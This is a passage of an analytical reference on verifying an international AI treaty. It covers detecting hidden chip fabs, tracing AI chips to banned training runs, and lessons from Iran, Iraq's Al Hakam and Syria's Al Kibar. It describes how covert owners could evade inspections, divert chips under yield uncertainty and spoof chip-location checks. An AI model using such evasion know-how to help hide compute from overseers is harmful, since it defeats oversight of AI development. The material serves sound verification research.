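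The project had no AI limit to evade, because no AI treaty existed. One of Reuters' sources said the goal was to get the United States "100% kicked out" of China's supply chains. Secrecy would have served that goal by making it harder for ASML to pursue former employees and for Western governments to cut off the trade in parts. But people involved called the project China's Manhattan Project, and an analyst who came across it while enforcing an AI treaty might well take it for a weapons program.

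Chinese companies have since become much more open about the technology. In May 2026 Huawei announced a way of making chips that compensates for its lack of the most advanced equipment (Dawn's *Huawei sidesteps US chip sanctions* (2026)). In October Richard Yu, who heads its consumer business, confirmed that Chinese EUV tools were in development, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai startup was publicising a prototype EUV light source, which it promised to commercialise within three to five years.

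*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought such announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. If so, export controls can lead a company to publicize its work as well as to hide it, depending on whether it wants to bargain or needs to protect its suppliers.

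Suppliers still need protection. In September the Financial Times reported that the leading Chinese-made lithography machine, an older type than EUV, used Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML (Stanciuc 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*).

### The Ministry of State Security's campaign

On 21 November 2026, The New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, had worked for at least two years to overcome Western restrictions on chips. Its chief, Chen Yixin, led a working group that helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips and gathered intelligence on the industry, according to The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). The reporters interviewed current and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe (Faisal, *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*, 2026).

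Although the methods were secret, the aim was public. In April Chen had written in a Communist Party journal that China must wage an "anti-blockade" struggle and master key technologies that it could not buy or get by asking, according to *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026).

China has rejected related espionage allegations as "pure fabrication". The allegations concern a businesswoman connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. An earlier Times report found that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government money flowed through companies associated with her family or business associates, and that some of the money funded data centers with Nvidia chips. The research did not establish whether the Chinese military had used the data centers' computing power. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed within days of the November reports (CNA's *US blacklists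 Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

Fuhrmann and Tkach treated an army's involvement with an enrichment plant as a sign of military purpose. A spy agency's involvement with a fab is weaker evidence of such a purpose. The ministry was reportedly helping companies get products that Washington had barred them from buying, so its involvement shows that the government considers AI chips important but reveals little about what any particular chip is for.

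The three cases are some evidence that owners with no AI treaty to break will still work hard to hide chipmaking. They don't show how common this is. All three come from one country under unusually heavy export controls, and they became news because they were secret. By contrast, SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, is a listed company with well-known fabs. The share of honest owners who would hide a fab might be over half among blacklisted companies and close to zero in Japan or the Netherlands. The analyst should therefore use the share for owners in the same position as the one being assessed.

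### Iran's version of the excuse

Iran gave much the same reasons for its own concealment. Its officials said that American pressure on suppliers had forced them to be discreet about buying enrichment technology, and that threats of attack had led them to build a second plant inside a mountain.

Sanctions explain why Iran bought discreetly, since a country that expects Washington to scare off its suppliers has good reason to keep its orders quiet. They are a much weaker explanation for what Iran kept from the IAEA. Iran could have reported the uranium it imported from China in 1991 without naming anyone who sold it centrifuge parts, and the agency must protect commercial secrets. Iran might reasonably answer that the United States sits on the agency's board and could have learned of the reports. But that worry applied to everything Iran told the inspectors, and Iran went on declaring its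 other nuclear sites throughout those years.

The fear of attack was well founded. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under safeguards, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants that Iran had declared. Declaring a plant helps an enemy target it, but Fordow's main protection was the rock above it, which still protected the plant after Iran reported it. No one bombed Fordow for more than fifteen years after that. The threat of attack also didn't explain why Fordow was too small for its stated purpose.

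Both excuses were weaker because Iran could lawfully have enriched uranium openly, under safeguards, as Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have done. An honest state usually gains from admitting inspectors, because their reports support its account of the plant's purpose. This may be why the purely civilian plants in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data were mostly public from the start.

In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, after the exposure of nearly two decades of concealment. Inspectors were by then visiting Natanz, so a defender of Iran could argue that openness did not protect it from pressure. But if Iran had declared everything from the beginning, the United States would have had a much harder time persuading the rest of the Council, though it would probably still have opposed the program.

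A blacklisted chipmaker has no such alternative, because no international agency will inspect its fab and vouch for it, and it may lose its equipment suppliers if it comes forward. The sanctions excuse applied to only part of what Iran hid, but it could apply to nearly everything such a company hides.

### What would make a hidden fab more suspicious

Negotiators could change this by removing the innocent reasons for secrecy. The natural first step is to require governments to declare fabs, but that might not be enough when a company is blacklisted. Its government would have to either breach the treaty or risk the company losing its suppliers.

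The owner of a fab that is already hidden when the treaty begins may have misled suppliers or broken export laws, so declaring the fab would amount to a confession. An amnesty could give such owners, say, six months to come forward without penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent. India promised Pakistan in 1992 that it would not possess chemical weapons, then declared a stockpile five years later when the convention came into force. The other members let India destroy the weapons and did not punish it.

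An amnesty for fabs would have to bind the US Commerce Department as well as the treaty's officials, since no owner would come forward if doing so would put it on the Entity List. It would also let some owners keep machines they had obtained illegally, which Congress would dislike. But after the amnesty's deadline, the owner of an older fab could no longer say that it had stayed silent for fear of being punished for past violations.

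Trade secrets need a different remedy, such as managed access, in which inspectors work within agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for this, and similar rules might reassure a defense ministry whose fab makes radar chips. To ease the fear of attack, negotiators could borrow from the 1988 agreement in which India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. The two countries exchange lists of those sites every January. Such a promise can fail, but without one, a government might fear that declaring its fabs would give an adversary a list of targets.

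Relief from export controls would probably matter most, and it would be the hardest to agree on. The House committee instead wants to apply controls on key tools to all of China. That would remove much of the advantage of putting a fab in another company's name, because suppliers would have to refuse every Chinese buyer. It would also give every Chinese chipmaker a reason to hide its purchases.

The alternative is to let fabs buy restricted equipment if they accept monitoring. Fabs would then lose suppliers by hiding, instead of risking that loss by coming forward as they do today. The United States would give up some of its lead in exchange, though according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), it is unclear whether the export controls gained the United States time or sped up China's technological independence.

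Invented numbers show how much these changes could matter:

| Situation | Cheating owners who hide their fabs | Honest owners who hide theirs | Secrecy factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisted company, no duty to declare | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Duty to declare, export controls unchanged | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Duty to declare, with amnesty, protection of secrets and relief from controls | 90% | 5% | 18 |

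The factor grows because fewer honest owners hide their fabs, while cheats hide at the same rate in every row. In practice, the better terms might tempt some cheats to declare their fabs and divert part of the output. If only half the cheats still hid, the factor in the bottom row would fall to 10, which is still strong evidence. A state outside the treaty would owe nobody a declaration and would get neither the amnesty nor the equipment, so hiding a fab would remain about as weak a sign of a covert AI program as it is now.

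## Establishing what the fab makes

Since hiding a fab is weak evidence under present conditions, the analyst has to find out what the fab makes. Trade records and former employees can reveal part of this without a site visit, and inspectors can learn most of the rest if the owner lets them in. Almost every clue has at least one innocent explanation, but some have far fewer than others.

### How the IAEA grades clues

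The IAEA was sorting clues of this kind long before anyone proposed inspecting fabs. In the late 1990s it drafted the Physical Model, an internal encyclopedia of the equipment, materials and techniques used in each step of the nuclear fuel cycle. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA Department*, explain that IAEA staff and consultants rate each indicator as strong, medium or weak, depending on how specific it is to one step. A material used in several steps rates low because an inspector who finds it can't tell which of those steps is under way.

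A specific indicator rarely turns up unless the suspected process is going on, so specificity corresponds to one half of a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the indicator when the process is absent. Reed and Feldman also propose rating how necessary an indicator is, which bears on the other half, the probability of seeing it when the process is present. Centrifuge makers can build rotors from either carbon fiber or maraging steel, a very strong alloy, so finding no carbon fiber is much weaker evidence against enrichment than finding no uranium.

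Where inspectors look also matters. A filament-winding machine is a sign of centrifuge manufacture because it can make carbon-fiber rotors, but nobody would use one in an enrichment plant. Similarly, a logic fab that sends its dies elsewhere for packaging would have no use for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the absence of HBM there would not show that the owner isn't making AI chips.

### What outsiders can learn

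Satellite images can help identify a building as a fab, but they can't show which chips it makes. Purchases reveal more. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest searching customs data for imports that far exceed what a state's declared sites need. They note that a state could evade a search for imported AI chips by making its own. So if a state has a fab, the useful records are those for chipmaking tools and materials.

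An order for EUV machines would show that the owner wants to make leading-edge logic or memory. Older lithography machines can make a much wider range of products. Fabs also use blank wafers and light-sensitive chemicals every month, so inspectors could roughly estimate output from a series of orders. These purchases don't distinguish AI chips from phone chips, but they could cast doubt on what the owner says the fab makes. For example, a government would struggle to explain why a fab needs EUV machines to make simple power-control chips for washing machines.

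The engineers who install and repair a fab's tools may know more about what it makes than the customs office does. Toolmakers often send them to keep complex machines running, so they see how the owner has set up the machines. They could probably identify the process generation, though not always the product.

Recruitment is a weaker clue, because a fab that hires designers of AI processors may want to make AI chips, but the same people can design graphics cards and server processors. Testimony from an employee who has seen the product is much better evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective, including for claims about chip production. Wasil and colleagues recommend legal protection and financial rewards for whistleblowers, citing the US securities regulator, which pays them 10 to 30%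 of the resulting penalties. They also warn that a determined state could stop its employees from making contact, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy. Even then, a technician who moves wafer carriers around a fab might know a product only by its code number.

The best evidence from outside the fab would be a link to memory and packaging. If the fab's owner is also buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in bulk, or sending wafers to a plant that bonds processors to memory stacks, the analyst can rule out most phone and car chips. The fab could still be making processors for scientific supercomputers, some networking chips, or AI chips for lawful customers. A careful buyer would use shell companies, so the analyst might find the HBM order but be unable to connect it to the fab.

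### The American definition of an advanced fab

US export rules already define an advanced fab, because they restrict what companies may sell to one. The relevant rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. In its February 2025 version, a seller generally needs a licence if it knows that American-controlled goods will help make chips at an "advanced-node" plant in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A plant qualifies if it makes any of these:

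- logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise from the silicon surface instead of lying flat;
- flash storage chips with 128 or more layers;
- DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, that exceeds set limits on density or has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

Through-silicon vias are vertical connections that let stacked memory dies communicate. Ordinary memory doesn't need thousands of them, so this part of the definition comes close to identifying HBM. The logic part is much less specific, because a fab that makes modern phone processors also meets it.

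The definition applies to each building separately. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), one restricted production line brings the whole building under control, but a 28-nanometre line in the next building is not controlled. An analyst who traces a machine to a large campus would therefore still have to find out which building received it. A seller that doesn't know what a plant makes still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment.

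A fab can meet this definition without making any AI chips. The Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) lists advanced weapons, supercomputing and surveillance alongside AI among the reasons for the controls. The definition also leaves out assembly, testing and packaging, where signs of AI production are easiest to find. The threshold is also a matter of choice, since a separate US rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, groups 28-nanometre logic with older technology, whereas the MIRI draft calls it advanced.

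American officials have also tried to separate AI chips from other advanced chips, and found it difficult even with the manufacturer's help. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company whose order reportedly matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC had printed the dies from masks in its own fab, apparently without realizing they were for a Huawei AI chip.

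The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a contract may forbid the manufacturer to analyze a customer's design file, and that the file is a poor guide to a chip's performance anyway. The bureau therefore told contract manufacturers to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below was an AI chip for data centers, unless a trusted company had designed it or a trusted packager attested that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The transistor count is estimated by multiplying the transistor density that the process allows by the area of the die.

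In both cases, someone credible has to vouch for the design or the finished package, and the owner of a hidden fab may not be able to offer such a person. The 30-billion-transistor limit also misses older AI chips. Nvidia's V100, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, has about 21 billion transistors in its processor. It takes roughly eight V100s to match an H100, but a state that could make enough of them might still break a treaty.

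### Al Hakam, the animal-feed factory

In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had to work out what a dual-use plant made. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq declared Al Hakam, a site southwest of Baghdad, as a civilian plant. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat*, Iraq said the plant made single-cell protein for chicken feed and a bacterium that farmers use as an insecticide. Both are real products, but the tanks used to grow them can also grow anthrax, so inspectors could not tell from the equipment alone what Al Hakam was for.

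The Security Council had set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In autumn 1994, UNSCOM inspectors tried to match the growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired with what it had used. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes their conclusion that this strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant.

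The United Nations (1995) reported in April that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories, and that about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the import was almost two centuries' supply, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. Hospitals usually buy media in packages of up to a kilogram, because an opened package spoils quickly, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

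Iraq called the order a one-off mistake and said that rioters had destroyed the missing media after the war. UNSCOM checked both claims. It had information that Iraq bought more media in 1989 and 1990, while the health ministry kept placing its usual small orders. Iraq said it had sent the media only to regions that later had riots, and not to the area around Baghdad, which had no riots. Iraq also produced delivery documents that it later admitted it had "recreated".

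Al Hakam's design also cast doubt on Iraq's claim that it was a feed plant. The plans included fine air filters for a building that was supposed to house animals for feeding. A laboratory testing infectious agents would need such filters, but a feed plant would not. Iraq said the plant would be one of the largest of its kind in the world, yet it could show no public announcement of it, and it had falsified the paperwork for a fermenter by naming a different site. The fermenters were also small for a feed plant. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, told The Christian Science Monitor for *The inspections maze* that producers of single-cell protein don't bother with tanks of 2,000 or 5,000 liters. "Most of them scoff at anything under 100,000," he said.

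Even so, in April 1995 UNSCOM concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used the materials to make biological agents. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq admitted on 1 July that it had made such agents at Al Hakam but denied putting them into weapons. It dropped the denial in August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq later said that Al Hakam had produced about 6,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 liters of anthrax in 1990. An UNSCOM team supervised the plant's demolition in 1996, according to FAS's *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*.

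The inspectors had made a strong case before anyone confessed, and part of their method would also work for a fab. HBM is the closest equivalent to growth media, since few companies make it and it has few uses. Suppose a state imports 10 million gigabytes of HBM, and its declared packaging plants can account for 4 million. At 80 gigabytes a chip, the missing 6 million would be enough for 75,000 H100-type AI chips. If the state said it was stockpiling the memory, it should be able to show inspectors the stockpile.

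Al Hakam's fine air filters were suspicious in a chicken-feed factory, but every modern fab has them because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. A logic fab probably has no comparable feature that only AI chips would need. Finding AI chips would also be less incriminating than finding thousands of liters of concentrated anthrax, because AI chips have lawful buyers.

### What inspectors could see inside

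Process generation is the easiest thing to establish inside a fab. Inspectors could measure the transistors on a piece of wafer under an electron microscope, or note which tools are on the floor. If the transistors were far too large for a competitive AI chip, inspectors could drop most of their suspicion. But even if the transistors were small enough, the fab could still be making chips for phones, routers or radar.

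An inspector could learn more about the product from the masks. A lithography machine can print an area of about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. The H100's die nearly fills that area, so its masks carry a single copy of the pattern, whereas masks for a phone chip of about 100 square millimetres have room for several. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the larger size or more than 600 of the smaller. An inspector could see these differences on the masks and wafers without learning anything about the circuit.

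A large die is only moderately good evidence of an AI chip, because some processors for servers, games and network switches are about as big. A small die doesn't rule one out either, since a designer can split an AI processor into several dies and join them in the package. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that a customer could order dies just under the transistor limit and have another company combine them into a more powerful processor.

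Design files could in principle show what the fab makes, but reading them takes experts and time, and the owner might hand over files that don't match the masks. Test programs are quicker to interpret. Before anyone cuts up a wafer, a machine touches each die with fine needles and runs a program to check that it works. The needles sit on a card custom-made to match the die's contacts. For an AI chip, the program has to test the circuits that multiply large grids of numbers and the connections to HBM. An owner who claimed to make only phone chips would struggle to explain having such a card and program, but could do this testing somewhere else.

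Production records would show how much of each product the fab had made. The software that routes wafer carriers between machines logs the masks used on each wafer, so a complete log would reveal even a 5% share of AI chips. But the owner controls the log, so inspectors would need to check it against purchases of wafers and chemicals and against the use counters on the machines. At Al Hakam, the UN required monthly records of raw materials, water consumption and quality control, partly so that it did not have to rely on any single document.

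A finished AI chip is much easier to recognize than the fab that made it, because the fab has no comparably distinctive shape. An X-ray of the unopened package shows the large dies and the memory stacks beside them. A laboratory can then cut into a die and examine its transistors, which often identifies both the manufacturer and the process. TechInsights connected a Huawei product with TSMC this way. An analyst may therefore learn more from a single sampled chip than from a day's tour of the plant, provided that someone can show where the chip came from.

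The table below grades these signs by the IAEA's principle of specificity. The grades are original to this reference and cover only whether the fab makes AI chips, not whether anyone will use them unlawfully.

| Sign | Grade | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for 16-nanometre logic or better | Weak | Phone, networking or radar chips |
| Recruitment of AI chip designers | Weak | Graphics or server processors; plans that came to nothing |
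| Masks with one die filling the printable area | Medium | Server, gaming or network-switch processors |
| Wafers going to an advanced packaging plant | Medium | Other products that the plant packages |
| Large HBM purchases by the fab's owner | Strong | Stockpiling; supercomputers; dies from another fab |
| Test programs for AI circuits and HBM connections | Strong | Prototypes that never went into production |
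| Finished AI chips with dies traced to the fab | Strong | Little, if the tracing is sound |

### What a clean inspection leaves open

If inspectors find none of these signs, the result applies mainly to the wafers in the building that day. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab, so an unannounced visit would cover work begun in the previous three months. The hypothetical fab with 20,000 wafers a month would hold about 60,000 at a time, in 2,400 carriers. If 5% were AI wafers, they would fill 120 carriers. Inspectors who opened 50 carriers at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one that held AI wafers.

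Those are good odds, but they depend on the inspection being a surprise. With a day's notice, the owner could drive 120 carriers to a warehouse, along with the masks. The owner could also make AI chips for a few months and then stop. By the following quarter only the records would show it, because, unlike uranium enrichment, the work would leave no telltale residue. A fab that really was making only phone chips could start on AI wafers the week after the inspectors left, if it had the masks ready.

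If a cheating owner had AI wafers in the building half the time, and inspectors had a 92% chance of detecting them when present, a visit would find none 54% of the time. If a visit to an honest owner's fab would never find any, the likelihood ratio is 0.54, so one clean visit reduces the odds of cheating by a little under half. A series of clean surprise visits would reduce them much further, as would permanent cameras that recorded no sign of cheating.

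Al Hakam is also a warning that a plant can make exactly what its owner says it makes and still be there for another reason. The inspectors arrived after the plant had stopped making anthrax, and the insecticide work they were shown was genuine. Several sources later told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had done this work between 1991 and 1996 to provide cover for the plant's equipment and capability.

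### Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

Frequent visits and cameras would also expose more of the fab. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring thorough enough to show a state is complying can also help an enemy attack it. If no level of monitoring can show compliance without making the state too vulnerable, the two sides will keep arming even when both would prefer a deal.

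Iraq after the Gulf War is one of their cases. Its government had reason to fear that inspections would expose the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on those forces. Iraq was also hiding weapons work in the early 1990s, so the fear of spying was not its only motive. Because both motives produce the same behavior, a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of hidden weapons work than it looks.

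The owner of a commercial fab would worry more about competitors. The fab's most valuable secrets are its yields and its recipes, which set the temperatures, gas mixtures and timings for hundreds of steps. A contract manufacturer also holds its customers' designs. The people best qualified to inspect a fab have often worked for a rival, and they will remember what they see.

Managed access can protect much of this, because inspectors don't need the recipes to find out what the fab makes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of searching them all. In a fab, the staff could cover the control screens and let inspectors pick wafer carriers at random. An instrument that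 both sides had tested could measure the dies and show only whether any exceeded an agreed size.

Inspectors might not need to enter the production area. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia. They could X-ray part of certain outgoing canisters to confirm that the missile inside was a permitted type, but they had no general right to tour the workshops. A fab's gates would be harder to watch because a thousand AI dies fit in a suitcase, while a missile needs a railway wagon. Inspectors would have to check every container that left the fab, including those carrying rubbish.

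Managed access works less well when the product is the secret. A defense ministry that doesn't want anyone to know which radar chip it is making could accept a test of die size if the chip is small. But the instrument would flag a large chip, and the inspectors would then have to look more closely at what the ministry wants to hide. The two sides might agree on a narrower question, such as whether the die has connections for HBM, but some military processors would have those too.

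An offer of managed access is also useful to the analyst if the owner refuses it. Refusing to let a rival's engineers walk through a fab is normal commercial behavior, so it is almost no evidence about whether the fab makes AI chips. An owner who won't even let a sealed instrument measure the dies has fewer innocent reasons for refusing, though protecting a large military chip would be one.

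## Tracing the chips to a forbidden program

If a fab's owner lets inspectors in, they may find that it makes AI chips, but those chips may not be going to a covert AI program. To show that they are, an analyst has to trace them from the fab through packaging plants and server makers to a data center, and then to a training run that breaks a limit. Each step leaves different evidence, and the evidence that matters most, from the training run, is the hardest to get.

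### From the wafer to the training run

Manufacturers often burn a code into each die to record its batch, wafer and position on the wafer. An investigator who finds the chip and has the fab's records can trace it to a particular wafer. A state making chips for a secret program would probably omit or falsify the code. An investigator could still cut the chip open and identify the manufacturer, but not the customer.

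The dies are then packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Few plants can do this, so their records of dies received and memory used are probably the best place to count finished chips. However, the name on the order may be an intermediary's.

Servers are harder to follow because their power supplies, network cards and cooling equipment are also used in ordinary computers. Buyers can hide the AI chips too. C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit trade, examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million, often within large orders covering many products and vendors. C4ADS could find these purchases because the contracts appeared in government documents, and a covert program would try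 to avoid leaving such records.

Large data centers are easier to spot than small ones. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. A site with 100,000 of them would draw about 140 megawatts and need a major grid connection or its own power station, while a site with 1,000 would draw 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Finding either site would not reveal what software it runs.

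A training run leaves logs, saved copies of the partly trained model, and the finished model. Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations used to train a language model by multiplying its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the tokens (pieces of text) used in training, then multiplying by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, just over the limit in the MIRI draft. An investigator who obtained the model could count its parameters, but would need the training records to learn the number of tokens.

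The chips might also go to a declared data center and be used there for a banned run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a check called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of how the chips have been used, outsiders verify the entries, and the operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Inspectors have little margin for error if the limit is strict. A run at the MIRI limit takes about 280,000 H100-hours, while 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million in a month. Inspectors would have to verify more than 96% of the month's use to rule out one banned run. If the operator spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to verify about 99.7% of that year's use.

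### Accounting for the chips

A simpler account compares the chips a fab should have produced with the chips inspectors can find. Suppose the hypothetical fab starts 12,000 AI wafers a year, each wafer yields 40 good dies, each die goes into one chip, and 5% of the chips fail in packaging. The fab should then produce 456,000 working chips a year. If inspectors find 400,000 at declared sites, 56,000 remain unexplained. Nuclear inspectors call such a gap "material unaccounted for", and they do not treat every gap as a theft.

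The trouble is that the 40 is an estimate. The table shows what happens if the true figure is a little lower or higher.

| Good dies per wafer | Working chips after packaging | Chips unaccounted for | Memory stacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 399,000 | None (the count is 1,000 over) | 2.1 million |
| 40 | 456,000 | 56,000 | 2.4 million |
| 45 | 513,000 | 113,000 | 2.7 million |

If the fab gets 35 good dies from a wafer, inspectors who assume 40 will accuse an honest owner of diverting 56,000 chips. If it gets 45 and the owner reports 35, the owner can divert 113,000 chips without creating a discrepancy in the records. Yields on a new process can change by more than this within a year, so inspectors could easily make either mistake.

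Production time can also make chips seem to be missing. Turning a wafer into finished AI chips takes nearly seven months, so at the end of a fab's first year, more than half the wafers started that year would still be in production. An inspector who didn't account for this would wrongly report a large diversion.

Memory provides a cross-check, because suppliers test the stacks before shipping them. If the packager used 2.1 million stacks, that supports the claim of 35 good dies per wafer. But a cheat who diverted dies would also want memory that wasn't in any records.

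Counting the bad dies as well as the good ones would be better. If each wafer has room for 60 dies, 12,000 wafers carry 720,000 whatever the yield. The owner could be required to present every die, as a chip or as scrap, and to let inspectors test a sample of the scrap. This would remove most of the guesswork, though some scrap can still be usable. Nvidia sells the H100 with some of its processing units switched off, which lets it use dies with small defects. A covert program might accept dies that a customer would reject.

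Even a very good account would miss a small diversion. The thousand H100-class chips that could break the MIRI draft's limit in 12 days are only about 0.2% of this fab's annual output. A large shortfall would not show where the chips had gone, since employees might have stolen them for resale or a dealer might have them in a warehouse. Someone who has just discovered a fab will not know how many wafers it has started, so the account is more useful once inspectors have regular access.

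### Evidence that links the fab to a program

When chips are missing, the analyst needs evidence about their destination. A reasonable ranking, strongest first, would be:

| Evidence | Main doubt | How investigators could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of a banned training run on machines containing the fab's chips | Logs may be forged or incomplete | A defector, a spy or a raid; automatic logging is immature and would be absent from a secret site |
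| The fab's chips in an undeclared data center | The site may do ordinary work, or a smuggler may have supplied it | Inspectors could count and sample chips today, if they knew where to go and the state let them in |
| Orders or budgets assigning chips to the program | Forgery, or a vague project name | Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers; possible today, but unpredictable |
| Testimony from insiders | Personal motives and partial knowledge | Whistleblower programs and interviews; could start with little preparation |
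| Staff or commanders in common | One ministry can run many unrelated projects | Company records, interviews and intelligence; possible today |

Physical evidence is stronger than documents and testimony because it is harder to fake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on a defector code-named Curveball, who had made up a fleet of mobile germ-weapon laboratories. The IAEA found that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged. An order for chips would be much more convincing if inspectors found those chips at the address on the order.

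Finding a large group of the fab's chips in an undeclared data center would prove a breach of the MIRI draft, even without training records. If an agreement only capped training runs, the analyst would also need evidence of a run that exceeded the cap.

Published proposals are strongest on data centers that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Inspectors could learn a great deal about a declared site from the technical layers, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until research has made substantial progress.

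*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that most of the methods it covers need years of work. In one method, chips would prove their location by responding to servers around the world, and the delay in each response would show the chip's distance from that server. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. A tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip seems closer to ready, since one version could probably be designed and tested within two years and then fitted to existing chips.

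None of this equipment would help much with a hidden fab, because its owner has no reason to build reporting features into the chips or attach monitors to them. The same report recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because so few companies can make the chips. That advice is sensible as long as every chipmaker is under observation, but a hidden fab would not be.

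Human sources are therefore the main hope at a secret site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. If each person who knows the program's purpose independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 86% with 2,000 such people and 18% with 200. A fab employs many people, but a careful state would tell very few of them where the chips were going.

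### Al Kibar, a reactor with a missing link

An analyst may have to judge a fab before anyone finds the data center. American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in 2007, when they studied a building at Al Kibar in the eastern Syrian desert. They became sure that it was a nuclear reactor, but they could not find the reprocessing plant that Syria would need to extract plutonium for a bomb from the reactor's fuel.

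*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes the evidence U.S. agencies gathered. They had seen signs since 2001 that North Korean nuclear specialists were working with senior Syrians. In 2005 they learned of a project in the region, searched satellite images and found a large building. They could not tell what it was for, because no cooling system or heavy electrical supply was visible from outside.

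According to Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, in April 2007 Israeli officials brought dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building. Analysts matched the windows and ducts in the photographs to those in the satellite images. The photographs also showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and a pattern of tubes much like those of the Yongbyon reactor, which had made North Korea's plutonium. Builders had later added thin walls and a false roof that disguised the building's outline.

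After the mistakes about Iraq, the White House wanted the finding tested. A private analyst who did not know the building's location studied the pictures and identified a North Korean reactor within days. A separate group of CIA analysts had instructions to prove it was something else. Zenko reports that they considered chemical weapons, rockets and a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad. The best alternative they found was that Syria had built a fake reactor.

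The reactor had no power lines, and it was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. The officials could think of no purpose for it except making plutonium for weapons. They expressed high confidence that it was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work. But they had only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had found neither a reprocessing plant nor work on a warhead. Crail pointed out in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* that they had not identified a source of fuel either.

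The officials believed that the reactor was for weapons, despite their "low confidence" rating. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, wrote in *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011) that he had told President George W. Bush so. The rating reflected how little direct evidence they had, since their belief rested mostly on having ruled out everything else.

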